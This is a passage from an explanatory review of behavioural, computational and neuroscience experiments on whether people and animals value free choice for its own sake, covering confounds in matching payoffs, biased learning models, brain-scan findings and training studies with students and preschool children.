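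In these balanced blocks, the students chose the high-divergence room significantly more often than chance. The average preference was about one standard deviation away from indifference (d = 1.02), a large effect by the usual conventions. The students earned about the same in both kinds of room ($10.84 and $10.72 a block), although they knew the money was fictional.

The high-divergence room also had more variety, with three colours instead of two. Someone who plays its two machines equally often gets outcomes with an entropy of 1.58 bits, compared with 0.88 bits in a room with identical machines. The 0.7-bit difference equals the divergence, because divergence is the entropy of the pooled outcomes minus the average entropy of each action's outcomes. Mistry and Liljeholm therefore could not have raised divergence while holding both entropies constant, whatever odds they chose.

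They addressed this in a second experiment, also with 24 students, by removing the choice in some rooms while keeping the variety. In each pair of rooms, the student picked the machines in one ("self-play") and a computer alternated between them in the other ("auto-play"). With expected payoffs equal, the students chose the high-divergence room more often when they would play in it themselves than when the computer would (d = 0.49). The preference for high divergence disappeared when the computer played in the high-divergence room and the student could play in the zero-divergence one (d = 0.02). The students also preferred self-play to auto-play more strongly between two high-divergence rooms than between two zero-divergence rooms (d = 0.45).

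The even split is less informative than it looks, because it came from a comparison between a varied room without choice and a less varied room with choice. Students who liked variety and choice equally would also have split evenly. They never had to pick between two rooms that the computer would play. The comparison between two high-divergence rooms is better evidence against variety as the explanation, because both rooms were equally varied.

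Liljeholm (2022), *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, was a follow-up with 120 people online that did include pairs of auto-play rooms. People picked the room whose machines differed more 58% of the time when they would play in both rooms, and 54% of the time when the computer would. The difference was significant but small (d = 0.20). The machines differed much less than in the 2016 experiments, with divergences of at most about 0.29 bits, so a weaker preference was to be expected.

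### Why control was still useful in the casino

The token values in the 2016 experiments changed every three to five blocks, always after the student had committed to a room. The students could therefore expect control to be useful, so u was not zero.

In one of the two other sets of values, green was worth $2, blue $1 and red $3, so the green machines paid $2.30 on average and the blue machines $1.60. In the other, green and blue swapped values, so the blue machines paid more. In a high-divergence room, a student could switch to the better machine and earn $2.30 a round under either set. A zero-divergence room paid $2.30 under one set and $1.60 under the other, an average of $1.95.

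If one block in four changes the balanced values to one of these sets, with equal chances of each, the high-divergence room is worth an extra ¼ × $0.35 a round to a student who cares only about money. That is about 9 cents, or 5% of the usual payoff. Actual earnings in the balanced blocks did not clearly show this advantage, but a student choosing between the rooms could only go by what might happen.

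The auto-play condition doesn't solve this problem. If the values change, a student who plays in a high-divergence room can earn $2.30 a round. A computer that alternates between the machines in that room earns $1.95, and a zero-divergence room pays $1.95 on average whether the student or the computer plays. A student interested only in money would therefore prefer self-play in a high-divergence room and have no preference among the other options. Those preferences would produce the main results of the second experiment.

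Some blocks in the first experiment also began with unequal values, and Mistry and Liljeholm interpret the results as showing that students gave up money for control. Students strongly preferred the high-divergence room when it had the higher average payoff (d = 1.20). When it had the lower average payoff, their choices did not differ significantly from chance (d = 0.34), as would be expected if a preference for control offset the difference in money. But the averages assume that students play both machines equally often. The high-divergence room averaged $1.95 because one of its machines paid $2.30 and the other $1.60. A student who played only the better machine would have earned $2.30, the same as in the zero-divergence room, and so would not have given up any money.

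On that view, the lack of a clear preference in those blocks is a problem for the idea of a bonus. The two rooms offered the same attainable payoff but only one offered control, so a student who gave control a bonus should have preferred that room. Perhaps the students did think in terms of averages, or did not trust themselves to keep picking the better machine. The balanced blocks are better evidence that the preference exists, but they do not show that it would exist if control were useless.

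Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that fixed token values might have weakened or removed the preference. They also suggest the preference might be a stable trait that people carry into settings where values do not change. Liljeholm's follow-up did not settle this, because its token values changed every round and people learned them only after choosing a room. It did correct the problem with averages by basing the payoffs of self-play rooms on the better machine. Liljeholm also found that planning for possible token values explained people's choices better than treating divergence as a reward.

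The experiments by Munuera and colleagues are stronger on this point because people knew the odds would stay fixed. In the block where one free image always paid and the other never did, a person planning only for money had no reason to prefer the free option. But these experiments could not separate a liking for choice from a dislike of having to follow the computer, as the first casino experiment could.

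### What people pay to keep a decision

If people value control, they should be willing to give up some money for it, and the amount is a rough measure of how much they value it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) measured this in *The intrinsic value of choice* by letting people delegate their decisions.

Fifty people completed the study. They first spent 120 trials picking between pairs of shapes, trying to win £10 on half the trials and avoid losing £10 on the other half. Unknown to them, the outcomes were random, so nobody could do better than 50% in the long run. On each later trial, they could choose for themselves or hand the decision to a computer "advisor", whose success rate and fee were on the screen. They did not see the results of these trials, so they could not learn anything by choosing for themselves.

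Participants delegated on about 29% of trials, whereas someone interested only in money would have delegated on half. When delegating was better, they kept the decision almost half the time, but when keeping it was better, they delegated only about 5% of the time. On trials with possible gains, this cost them an average of £0.71 per decision.

The researchers then estimated how much an advisor had to be worth before people were equally likely to delegate or decide for themselves. On trials with possible gains, a person choosing alone could expect £5, but on average an advisor had to be worth £8.15. The £3.15 difference is the control premium. An advisor who was right 80% of the time and charged nothing would have been worth £8, so the average participant would have been slightly more likely to refuse that offer than accept it. On trials with possible losses, the premium was £4.18.

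Overconfidence could produce the same behaviour, because people who think they are good at picking shapes have a financial reason to choose for themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore asked participants how accurate they thought they were. The average answer was about 57%, which makes a person's own choice seem worth roughly £5.70 instead of £5. When the researchers used each person's own estimate, the premium fell to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. They also used a separate gambling task to adjust for attitudes to risk and loss. Participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average, which suggests they knew they were losing money.

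The correction for overconfidence may be incomplete. Participants estimated their overall accuracy only once, at the end, but they had seen the shapes on every trial before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who felt 57% accurate overall might have felt 80% sure about a particular pair, and would have had good reason to keep that decision. Some participants may also have distrusted the advisors or disliked paying fees, and either would look like a preference for control.

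The premium people give up for control also varies a lot between experiments. A premium of £2.50 is about 44% of what participants thought their own choices were worth. In a 2014 experiment by Owens and co-authors, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, people could bet on their own quiz answers or a partner's, and gave up only 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. Munuera and colleagues found that people became indifferent when the forced option was worth 17% more. These percentages are calculated differently, but they vary too much to treat the premium from one task as a measure of how much a person values control in general.

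### How failures of matching show up

Each of these problems leaves a different pattern in the data, which an experimenter can look for.

| What the experimenter failed to match | Why it makes the free option attractive | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Best available payoff | The averages are equal, but a chooser can stick to the better action | The preference grows with the payoff gap between the actions |
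| Future usefulness | Payoffs may change after the person commits | The preference disappears when people know that payoffs are fixed |
| Outcome uncertainty | The free option has more predictable results, or riskier ones for people who like risk | People show the same preference when a computer chooses in both options |
| Variety | The free option gives a wider range of outcomes | People prefer the more varied option even when a computer chooses in both |
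| Information | The free option offers something to learn | The preference declines as the outcomes become familiar |
| Effort or time | The free option is quicker or easier | The preference follows differences in response times or the work required |
| Favourite location or colour | A chooser can always pick it | Individuals who prefer the free option nearly always pick the same key, and the preference disappears when the forced option also offers that key |
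| Confidence in one's own skill | People expect to choose better than they do | The preference shrinks after a correction for their own estimates |
| Dislike of being forced | The forced option means following orders | The preference disappears when people can choose freely in both options |

An average can hide some of these signs. In the 2026 pigeon experiment, the researchers saw the location bias only because they looked at each bird. Effort can also discourage choosing, which is usually more work than following an instruction, so a preference for choosing is more convincing when it persists despite the extra work.

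### What equal payoffs cannot remove

Even a perfectly matched experiment removes only u. Throughout their lives, choosing has often brought people what they wanted, and an hour of equal payoffs does not erase what they learned. In the experiments by Munuera and colleagues, participants preferred the free option from the start of the test, although they had never chosen between the two options during training, so they may well have brought the preference with them.

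Most blocks of their first experiment included 48 training trials with each option. That is enough to remove nearly all of an outdated cached value at a learning rate of 0.1, but not at 0.01. The steady preference the researchers observed is therefore evidence against a cached value that updates quickly, but not against one that updates slowly.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that choice may have become rewarding because it so often accompanied reward. When they call the value of choice "intrinsic", they mean that money in the experiment does not explain it. Choice could still be a conditioned reinforcer, preferred entirely because of past rewards. Catania and Sagvolden likewise allowed that their pigeons might have learned the preference or inherited it. To find out which, an experimenter has to control how much reward choosing brought before the test as well as during it.

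## Fitting learning models and reading brain signals

People might prefer to choose because of how they learn, even when payoffs are equal and past rewards are controlled for. If they give more weight to successes they brought about themselves, they will come to overvalue the options they chose freely. They would then show a free-choice premium even if they placed no value on control itself and choosing had never brought them more reward than following orders.

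### Learning more from one's own successes

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, propose that the brain amplifies positive prediction errors after free choices. In simplified form, the rule for updating an option's stored value Q is

Q ← Q + kα(r − Q) after a free choice that turns out better than expected

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) in all other cases

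where α is the learning rate and k is greater than 1. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its value stops drifting when the average upward push, kαp(1 − Q), equals the average downward push, α(1 − p)Q, which happens at

Q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If the option pays half the time and k is 2, its value settles around 0.67 after free choices and 0.5 after forced ones. Without discounting, a room takes on the value of the choice it leads to, so the gambler values the room leading to the free choice about 0.17 more than the room leading to the forced one.

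This premium is an error in a cached value, but unlike an outdated value, it does not fade, because every new win gets the extra weight. The value is still around 0.67 after a thousand visits. A researcher who waited for outdated values to decay and attributed whatever remained to a bonus would be wrong about this gambler.

Cockburn and his co-authors explain why a brain might learn this way (Brown University, 2014). Dopamine reaches the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, where it should strengthen only the connections behind the rewarded action. They suggest that another brain structure detects when the striatum has selected an action and then lets through a stronger dopamine signal. On this account, the preference for freely chosen options is a side effect of strengthening the right connections.

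They tested the idea on 80 people, who learned how often various Japanese characters won or lost a point. The chances of winning ranged from 20% to 80%. People chose freely among some characters, and the game told them which of the others to take. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* that the comparison was fair because each free choice had an exact copy among the forced trials, so anyone who learned the same way from both would end up with the same values. People then saw characters in pairs and picked the one they thought more likely to win. On average, they favoured a character they had chosen freely over its equally good forced counterpart, but only if it won more often than it lost.

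The model predicted this limit. A constant bonus would lead to much the same preferences unless people sampled the losing characters often. It would raise the value of every freely chosen character, including the losers, but people who are trying to win rarely pick a losing character, so they have few chances to learn an inflated value for it. Suppose estimates start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and someone picks the 80% character 40 times and the 20% character 5 times. With k at 2, free choice adds about 0.09 to the estimate for the winner and 0.04 to the estimate for the loser. A bonus of 0.1 per choice would add about 0.10 and 0.04.

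The genetic evidence concerns DARPP-32, a gene that affects how dopamine changes connections in the striatum. In people with one variant, the preference for freely chosen characters was strongest for those that won 80% of the time. In people without that variant, it was strongest for those that won 60% of the time. The researchers' model has separate "go" and "no-go" pathways, and changing the balance of learning between them reproduced both groups' preferences. In a later version of the model, described in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, positive prediction errors strengthen the go pathway and negative ones weaken it.

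This result links the preference to learning in the striatum, but it does not show that free choice amplifies dopamine signals. Niv and her co-authors point out that the gene probably altered the balance between the pathways, not the amplification itself. The researchers also looked at three genes in only 80 people, so the association needs replication.

Attention could have the same effect as amplified dopamine. People may watch the options and results more closely, and so learn more from them, when they have to earn a reward than when they are following instructions. Niv and her colleagues also consider random fluctuations in how good an option seems. People would tend to choose an option when it happened to look good, and the extra activity in the striatum could strengthen learning. However, this should favour options that started with low values, and the experiment found the opposite.

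Later experiments support the idea that people learn differently after free choices. ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020) describes four experiments in which Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested about a hundred people. Participants gave more weight to gains than to losses after free choices, but equal weight to both after forced ones. According to the abstract in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, this bias did not depend on whether rewards were common or rare, or on whether choosing meant acting or holding back. Simulated agents with the bias did better on the same tasks, so evolution may have favoured it.

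### Taking the best of several guesses

The tendency to overrate a free option by judging it on its best-looking image is called the maximization bias. It inflates the value of choice even if people learn equally from free and forced trials. For two options that are really worth μ each, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the higher estimate averages

μ + σ/√π

With 24 tries at each of two images that both pay half the time, σ is about 0.10. With errors of that size, the image that happens to pay more often will seem, on average, to pay 56% of the time.

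Q-learning has this bias because it uses the highest stored value as its estimate of what a situation is worth. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning (2010) reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. A lucky run that inflates an action's value in one set then does not inflate the value taken from the other.

The bias should grow with the number of options. With four equally good images, the highest estimate would be about 10 percentage points too high instead of 6. But Catania, de Souza and Ono reported that pigeons' preference for free choice does not reliably grow as experimenters add keys. The bias disappears when one option is clearly better.

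### Testing the explanations with certain rewards

Munuera and colleagues varied the odds from block to block, which can help separate these explanations. The 58 participants in their first experiment took the free option on 64% of test trials across all blocks.

The second experiment, with 36 new participants, measured how much extra reward would offset this preference. The better of the two free images paid 75% of the time throughout. People took the free option on 68% of trials when the forced image also paid 75% of the time, 49% when it paid 85%, and 39% when it paid 95%. They became indifferent when the forced image paid 88% of the time, which is 17% more often than the better free image. Even when the forced image paid 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 people sometimes chose the free option.

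The price was in euro symbols on a screen, which were not paid out. Participants received a basic fee of €30, plus €10 that they were told depended on performing all the trials correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that large enough direct payments would eliminate the preference in most people.

If people always took the option with the higher value, a bonus of 0.13 of a reward would produce that indifference point, because 0.75 + 0.13 = 0.88. Amplifying positive prediction errors by a factor of about 2.4 would do the same by raising the stored value of the better free image to 0.88. But the two explanations predict different results in the first experiment, where the best free image and the forced image were rewarded equally often. The table shows the predicted advantage of the free option in each of the three main blocks.

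| How often the best image paid | Bonus of 0.13 | Amplification by 2.4 | Maximization bias | Free choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 65% |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.13 | About 0 | 62% |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 66% |

Amplification has no lasting effect when a reward is certain. Once the value of an image that is always rewarded reaches 1, there are no more positive surprises to amplify, so stronger learning would only get it there sooner. Yet people preferred free choice about as much in the certain block as in the others, and their preference stayed steady throughout the test. This favours a bonus over amplification as the main explanation, though the comparison assumes that everyone has the same bonus or the same k.

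Participants' estimates of how often each image gave a reward, collected after each block of the second experiment, also count against amplification. Their average estimates for the better free image were between 70% and 73%, slightly below the true 75%, and they were about equally accurate for free and forced images. Amplification strong enough to explain their choices would have raised the stored value to 88%. A stored value need not match a stated estimate, but Cockburn's participants showed their bias when picking the character they thought more likely to win, which also required judging odds.

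A cached value from earlier life remains possible, because one that fades slowly would produce an equally steady preference in all three blocks.

### When the computer swaps the image

In a third experiment, Munuera and colleagues weakened the link between what people picked and what they got. Every image paid 75% of the time, but the computer replaced the image a person had picked with the other one on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block. It did this after both free and forced choices. The same 36 people did this experiment before the second one.

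The swaps greatly reduced people's control over which image appeared. The instrumental divergence between the two free actions fell from 1 bit with no swaps to 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. A bonus proportional to divergence would have shrunk by 88% at the 30% rate. People chose the free option on 69% of trials when there were no swaps, and this fell by only 2.4 percentage points with 15% swaps and 5.4 points with 30%.

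The fall was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise. The data are compatible with both no fall and one nearly three times as steep as the estimate. They suggest, but do not establish, that people may like choosing for themselves even when the choice has less effect.

People did respond to the swaps in other ways. As swaps became more common, people were less likely to return to the free option after a forced trial, but just as likely to choose it again after a free trial. After an ordinary free trial, they were more likely to stay with their image if it had been rewarded. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original choice whether or not they had received a reward.

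Munuera and colleagues interpret this repetition as an attempt to keep control, even if it means fewer rewards. They also describe a simpler strategy that fits the data, in which people learn from rewards that follow their own actions and ignore those that follow a swap. This strategy is consistent with the idea that learning depends on having caused the outcome, and it would not require control to be rewarding.

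### What the model fits compared

Fitting a learning model means finding the learning rate, choice noise and other settings that make a person's actual choices most probable. Munuera and colleagues fitted 48 models to each person and scored them with a criterion that penalises extra settings. Some models added a bonus, ρ, to whatever a free choice paid:

r = payoff + ρ

Of the 41 people in the first experiment who preferred free choice overall, 33 were best described by a model with this bonus. Models with the bonus also predicted choices better than models with a fixed tendency to pick the free option, which left that option's learned value unchanged. Explaining people's choices in the second experiment also required a bonus.

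The models could also vary in how much attention they gave to the worst possible result. A pessimistic learner values the free option at

β × (value of the better image) + (1 − β) × (value of the worse image)

where β is between 0 and 1. Take someone with β at 0.8 and a bonus of 0.13. When all images pay half the time, the free option is worth 0.63 and the forced one 0.5, so this person prefers to choose. When one free image always pays and the other never does, the free option is worth 0.8 + 0.13 = 0.93 and the forced one 1, so the preference reverses. A pessimistic model best described 16 of the 58 people, and for 14 of them it included a bonus. Most of the pessimists liked choosing when the odds were low and avoided it as the gap between the images grew, although they rarely picked the worse image in the test. The steady average in the table therefore hides people whose preferences changed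 in opposite directions.

A model with a bonus fits better than the others in the set. But none of the 48 models had separate learning rates for good and bad news after free choices. Those with two learning rates used them for the two stages of a trial. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that a bonus and unequal learning rates can mimic each other, since Chambon's team found that altering the outcomes of free choices in a model reproduced the effects of unequal rates. They say that ruling out either explanation will probably take specially designed tasks.

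More importantly for the question of whether control is rewarding, every model gave the free and forced options the same starting value, either 0 or 0.5. None of the models could represent someone who came to the laboratory with a high cached value for choosing. If that value faded slowly, a model with a bonus for choosing would probably have fitted that person best, even though they experienced no such bonus. A fair comparison would include a model with a separate starting value for the free option and a separate learning rate for revising it.

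### Repetition that looks like biased learning

A tendency to repeat earlier choices, which psychologists call perseveration, can also make someone seem to learn more from success than from failure. Repeating a choice looks like learning after a win and like a failure to learn after a loss. If people mostly repeat their own choices, and not those the computer made for them, perseveration could be mistaken for a learning bias that appears only after free choices.

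Many researchers try to separate a learning bias from a tendency to repeat choices by fitting a model that allows for both. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested this method in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, using data from ten published experiments. They fitted a model in which people learn equally from good and bad news but tend to repeat their choices, and used the fitted settings to simulate new participants. They then fitted the combined model to these simulated participants, who had no learning bias, and still found one in nearly every experiment.

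The fitting method caused part of the problem. Researchers often use a prior, an initial assumption about which parameter values are plausible, that pulls the estimate of perseveration towards zero. The remaining repetition can then show up in the estimates as a learning bias. Removing the priors reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in each experiment with the false bias that their simulated repeaters produced. Some published findings no longer passed this test, but they still found evidence of biased learning when they combined the experiments. Biased learning is probably real, but single experiments may exaggerate it.

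The same concern applies to the bonus. Munuera and colleagues included people's tendency to repeat their last choice between the free and forced options, but put the same kind of prior on it. In their third experiment, the previous choice strongly predicted the next one. If the estimate of this tendency is too low, the estimate of the bonus could be too high, at least in people who begin by favouring the free option.

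### Brain responses to the promise of a choice

If choosing is rewarding, a signal that a choice is coming might activate parts of the brain that respond to money or food. Leotti and Delgado looked for this response in *The inherent reward of choice* (2011). People in a brain scanner saw a cue telling them whether they would choose between two cards or take the one the computer selected. The cards paid equally well. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* (Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues, 2019) reports that cues announcing a choice produced greater activity in reward-related regions, but that the design did not clearly separate the response to the cue from the response to the reward.

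Romaniuk and colleagues scanned 122 people during a revised version of the task, with a variable delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds between selecting a card and seeing the result. Cues announcing a choice again produced more activity in the putamen, which is part of the striatum, and in several other regions. The difference in the left putamen was smaller in people with more symptoms of depression. Afterwards, 93% of participants said they preferred the trials with a choice.

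In the revised task, the choice cue also predicted more points. One card now had an 80% chance of giving 100 points, and the other had a 20% chance. The computer copied each person's choices three trials later to keep the rewards similar, but the median ratio of points from trials without a choice to points from trials with one was only 0.62. A cue that predicts more points should come to activate the striatum whether or not people like choosing. The researchers adjusted for differences in points between people, but this might not remove an effect common to everyone.

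Even if rewards were perfectly matched, the response would be ambiguous, because the striatum responds to prediction errors. Suppose winnings average 0.5 with or without a choice, and the two cues appear equally often. A person who gets a bonus of 0.1 for choosing learns to value the choice cue at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. She expects 0.55 before either appears, so the choice cue produces a prediction error of +0.05. If she instead gets no bonus but has learned from past rewards to value being offered a choice at 0.6, the prediction error is again +0.05. Romaniuk and colleagues modelled the cues as signals that gain value from the rewards that follow, as conditioned reinforcers do.

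The rest of the trial is more informative in principle. If the extra 0.1 is an outdated cached value, her winnings will fall short of expectations by 0.1 on average, and the response to the cue should shrink as the session goes on. If it is a bonus, she receives it when she chooses, so there is no shortfall. If the explanation is amplified learning, winning should produce an especially strong response when she chose the card herself.

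Romaniuk and colleagues found more activity in parts of the striatum and in the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons, when people saw the results of their own choices. But this increase was for wins and misses combined. Choice changed the gap between responses to wins and misses only in a frontal region, where activity was greatest when people had chosen for themselves and failed to win. That does not look like amplified reward signals, though brain scans can miss small effects.

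Electrical recordings from the scalp also suggest a more general effect. *My choice, my actions* (2024) reports that freedom of choice increases the brain's response to both good and bad feedback, and attributes this to people having determined the outcome themselves rather than to its usefulness. This fits Niv's suggestion that people pay more attention to the results of their own choices.

In *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (2020), Norton and Liljeholm looked for a brain signal related to the amount of control people had. They treated instrumental divergence as a substitute for reward and added it to the money a person could expect to win in a gambling room. This combined value predicted people's choices better than money alone, and activity in two areas at the front of the brain rose and fell with it. Activity in one of these areas,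 the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, often tracks how much people want something.

Such a signal shows that the brain takes control into account when it values a room, but a bonus, a cached value or planning could each produce it. Planning is hard to dismiss because it explained choices better than a reward for divergence did in Liljeholm's later behavioural experiment.

### Checks to ask for before trusting a model

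Researchers can check whether their method is able to give the right answer by testing it on simulated people whose preferences they know. In parameter recovery, they simulate people with bonuses of, say, 0 to 0.3, fit the model and check whether the estimates match the bonuses they set. In model recovery, they simulate people from each rival explanation, fit every model to all of them and count how often they select the correct one.

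The count matters because a model can win for people it does not describe. Suppose a bonus model wins for 90% of simulated people who have a bonus and for 60% of those with a slowly fading cached value. If it then wins for 80% of real participants, the share x who actually have a bonus satisfies

0.9x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.8

so x is about two-thirds, assuming that everyone has one or the other. Had the model won for 60% of the real participants, the result would have been consistent with nobody having a bonus.

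The rival models need to include the explanations a sceptic would propose. For the free-choice premium, these are a high starting value for choice, unequal learning from good and bad news, a tendency to repeat choices, and planning for future changes. Recovery checks by Munuera and colleagues showed that their data could not easily distinguish two standard forms of learning. But such checks cannot reveal a problem with an explanation that is not among the models tested.

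The simulations should use the same number of trials as the real experiment and settings fitted to the real participants. Vidal-Perez and colleagues explain that earlier simulations, in which the combined model could separate biased learning from perseveration, covered only one kind of task and used assumed settings. The model failed to separate the two with other tasks and more realistic settings. A reader should also look for results with weaker priors. The best model in a comparison can still describe people badly, so the paper should also show that the winning model reproduces the main findings, such as the preference for choice when rewards are certain.

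More trials can improve recovery, but only a different experiment could tell apart learners like Ana and Ben, whose choices follow the same probabilities.

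## Changing how well choice has paid in the past

If a preference for choosing is a value cached from past rewards, an experimenter should be able to change it by changing how much reward choosing brings. The most direct test is to measure the preference while choosing and not choosing bring equal rewards, make choosing bring more or less reward for a while, and then make the rewards equal again to see whether the preference has changed and how long the change lasts.

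Someone with an intrinsic bonus would also respond to this training, because she too learns from payoffs. The two explanations differ mainly in the final preference they predict. Suppose two people start with a free-choice premium of 0.2, and choosing then brings such poor rewards that both come to avoid it. Once payoffs have been equal again for long enough, the person with the intrinsic bonus should return to a premium of 0.2. If the other person's premium was an outdated cached value, she should return only to indifference, because nothing in her recent experience would rebuild it.

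### How the concurrent-chains procedure works

Most of these experiments use concurrent chains, the two-stage design that Catania used with pigeons. Picking an option is the initial link, and what follows, up to and including the reward, is the terminal link. *An Evaluation of the Value and Conditioning of Choice as a Reinforcer* (Ackerlund Brandt, 2013) describes a version for preschool children.

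The experimenter first finds out which of 16 foods a child likes best by offering them in every pair. On each trial of the main experiment, the child sees three identical stacks of picture cards. One stack has a plate with five identical pieces of her favourite food behind it and a drawing of a hand pointing at her in front. Another has the same food behind it, but the hand points at the experimenter. The third has an empty plate behind it and a blank sheet in front.

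The child picks a stack, which measures her preference, and then names the picture on one of its cards. If she picked the stack with the hand pointing at her, she picks one of the five pieces of food. If she picked the one with the hand pointing at the experimenter, the experimenter picks a piece and gives it to her. If she picked the blank stack, she gets only praise. A session has 15 trials, and a new trial starts every 15 seconds, so no option gets her food sooner.

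The blank stack shows whether the child is paying attention to the food, but not whether she understands the hands. A child who ignores the hands would pick the two stacks with food about equally often and seem indifferent to choosing.

Experiments with pigeons need a further precaution because many pigeons prefer one side. Catania, de Souza and Ono repeatedly swapped the sides of the free and forced options within each session, and marked the keys with circles or plus signs to show which arrangement applied. Suppose a bird makes 64% of its first-stage pecks on the left when the free option is on the left, and 28% when it is on the right. The bird has a slight bias to the right, since it pecks left 46% of the time on average, and the 36-point difference is a measure of its preference for free choice.

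### Students who learned to pick their own numbers

In *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011) used concurrent chains in a computer game of chance. In the free-choice option, students picked three of eight numbers and their order. In the restricted option, the computer picked the three numbers and students chose only their order. Students won a point about half the time with either option.

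Ackerlund Brandt reports that the researchers screened 11 undergraduates and continued with the seven who did not prefer free choice. Four strongly preferred the restricted option and three had no clear preference. The researchers then rewarded free choice more often. They began this at different times for different students, so that a change following each start would be hard to attribute to practice. All seven came to prefer free choice. After the rewards were made equal again, the change was robust and lasting in five.

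This is good evidence that a history of better payoffs can create a preference for choosing. It is weaker evidence that the resulting value fades slowly. During training, the game made the students try both options on some trials, but Ackerlund Brandt reports that the five still preferred free choice after these compulsory trials had ended. By then, a student who avoided the restricted option would seldom have found out that it was now just as good.

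For example, suppose training leaves a student valuing free choice at 0.7 and the restricted option at 0.3, and both now pay 0.5 on average. Under the softmax rule with λ at 0.2, she picks free choice 88% of the time, so its value soon falls to about 0.5. She has rarely tried the restricted option, so its value may still be near 0.3. She would then still pick free choice 73% of the time, even though her value for it is now correct. Continuing the compulsory trials after the payoffs become equal would remove this problem.

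Karsina and his co-authors also tried the reverse training, in which the restricted option brought rewards more often. It did not increase any student's preference for that option afterwards. This might mean that a preference for choice is easier to create than to remove, but the students had already been trained in favour of choice, and the order of training may have affected the result.

### What players believed about the odds

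The students may have concluded that picking their own numbers won more often. If so, they were planning with an outdated belief about the game, and choosing itself need not have gained any value. This belief and a cached value would have the same effect on which button a student clicked.

In *Effects of Differential Reinforcement and Rules With Feedback on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and colleagues (2012) asked six adults about the odds of winning in a similar game. This time, they made the restricted option more rewarding in some phases and equalized the rewards in others. They also gave four of the six participants accurate rules about the odds and a running count of the points won with each option.

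Results varied between people, but their preferences generally matched what they said about the odds more closely than they matched the real odds. This suggests that beliefs explain at least part of such shifts, although people may also infer their beliefs from their own choices. People reported the odds more accurately when they had the rules and the count.

Preferences matched the number of points won with each option even more closely. This is hard to interpret because the number of points depends on how often a person picks each option. Someone who picks free choice on 30 of 40 trials, with a 50% chance of winning with either option, will win about 15 points from free choice and 5 from the restricted option. Free choice accounts for 75% of her picks and about 75% of her points, whatever caused her preference.

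The evidence for a cached value would be better if a person correctly said that the odds were now equal, expected them to stay equal, and still preferred the option that used to bring more reward. The researcher would also need to know that the person did not have this preference before training.

### Making choice pay better or worse for children

Young children are less likely than undergraduates to have theories about odds, and many already prefer to choose before any training. In the first of these studies, as Ackerlund Brandt recounts, Tiger, Hanley and Hernandez (2006) found that five of six preschoolers preferred to choose between identical treats, though two of the five did not keep the preference. The sixth preferred not to choose. But the plate for the choice option held five treats and the other plate only one, which may have looked like a smaller reward. Schmidt, Hanley and Layer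 (2009) put five treats on both plates, and five of six children again preferred to choose. In their second experiment, the rewards were office stickers that the children were not expected to like much, and all seven preferred to choose.

Ackerlund Brandt tested 30 children aged between two and a half and just over five. Twenty preferred to choose, ten picked the two options with food about equally often, and none preferred to have the experimenter choose. A preference learned from experience might well grow with age. Six of the 15 children under four were indifferent, compared with four of the 15 older ones, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.70). A study would need nearly 200 children in each age group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

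Eleven of these children went on to a training phase of 25 sessions, or 375 trials. For some, choosing now led to a plate of eight different foods they liked, while the experimenter's plate held two pieces of a food they liked much less. For others, the plates were swapped. During training, every child mostly picked the option with the better food. Ackerlund Brandt then put identical treats back on both plates. The table shows the average number of times each child picked the option of choosing in 15 trials with equal plates.

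| Child | During training, choosing paid | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Better | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| Jody | Better | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Carrie | Better | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cate | Better | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Valerie | Better | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Claire | Worse | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Larra | Worse | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Cole | Worse | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Ezra | Worse | 9.0 | Clearly preferred choosing for four sessions, then had no clear preference |
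| Kelly | Worse | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Elle | Worse | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Jody, second round | Worse | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Carrie, second round | Worse | 9.7 | 11.2 |

Training in favour of choice worked for three of five children, and one of them, Lucy, changed a great deal. Training against choice made none of eight children prefer the experimenter's option. Kelly and Elle, who had been indifferent, even came to prefer choosing after 25 sessions in which it brought them worse food.

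A cached value should have moved the other way. Ackerlund Brandt suggests that the children had gone so long without choosing that they wanted choice more, as they might want a food they had not eaten for a while. Kelly, for example, picked the choosing option only about 20 times in 375 training trials. If this explanation is right, the children valued something about choosing besides the food it had recently brought. But the explanation came after the results, and testing it would require keeping children from choosing without also pairing choice with bad food.

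Ackerlund Brandt, Dozier and colleagues (2015) published this work as *The value of choice as a reinforcer for typically developing children*. They conclude that the unequal outcomes had no reliable and durable effect on what the children picked afterwards.

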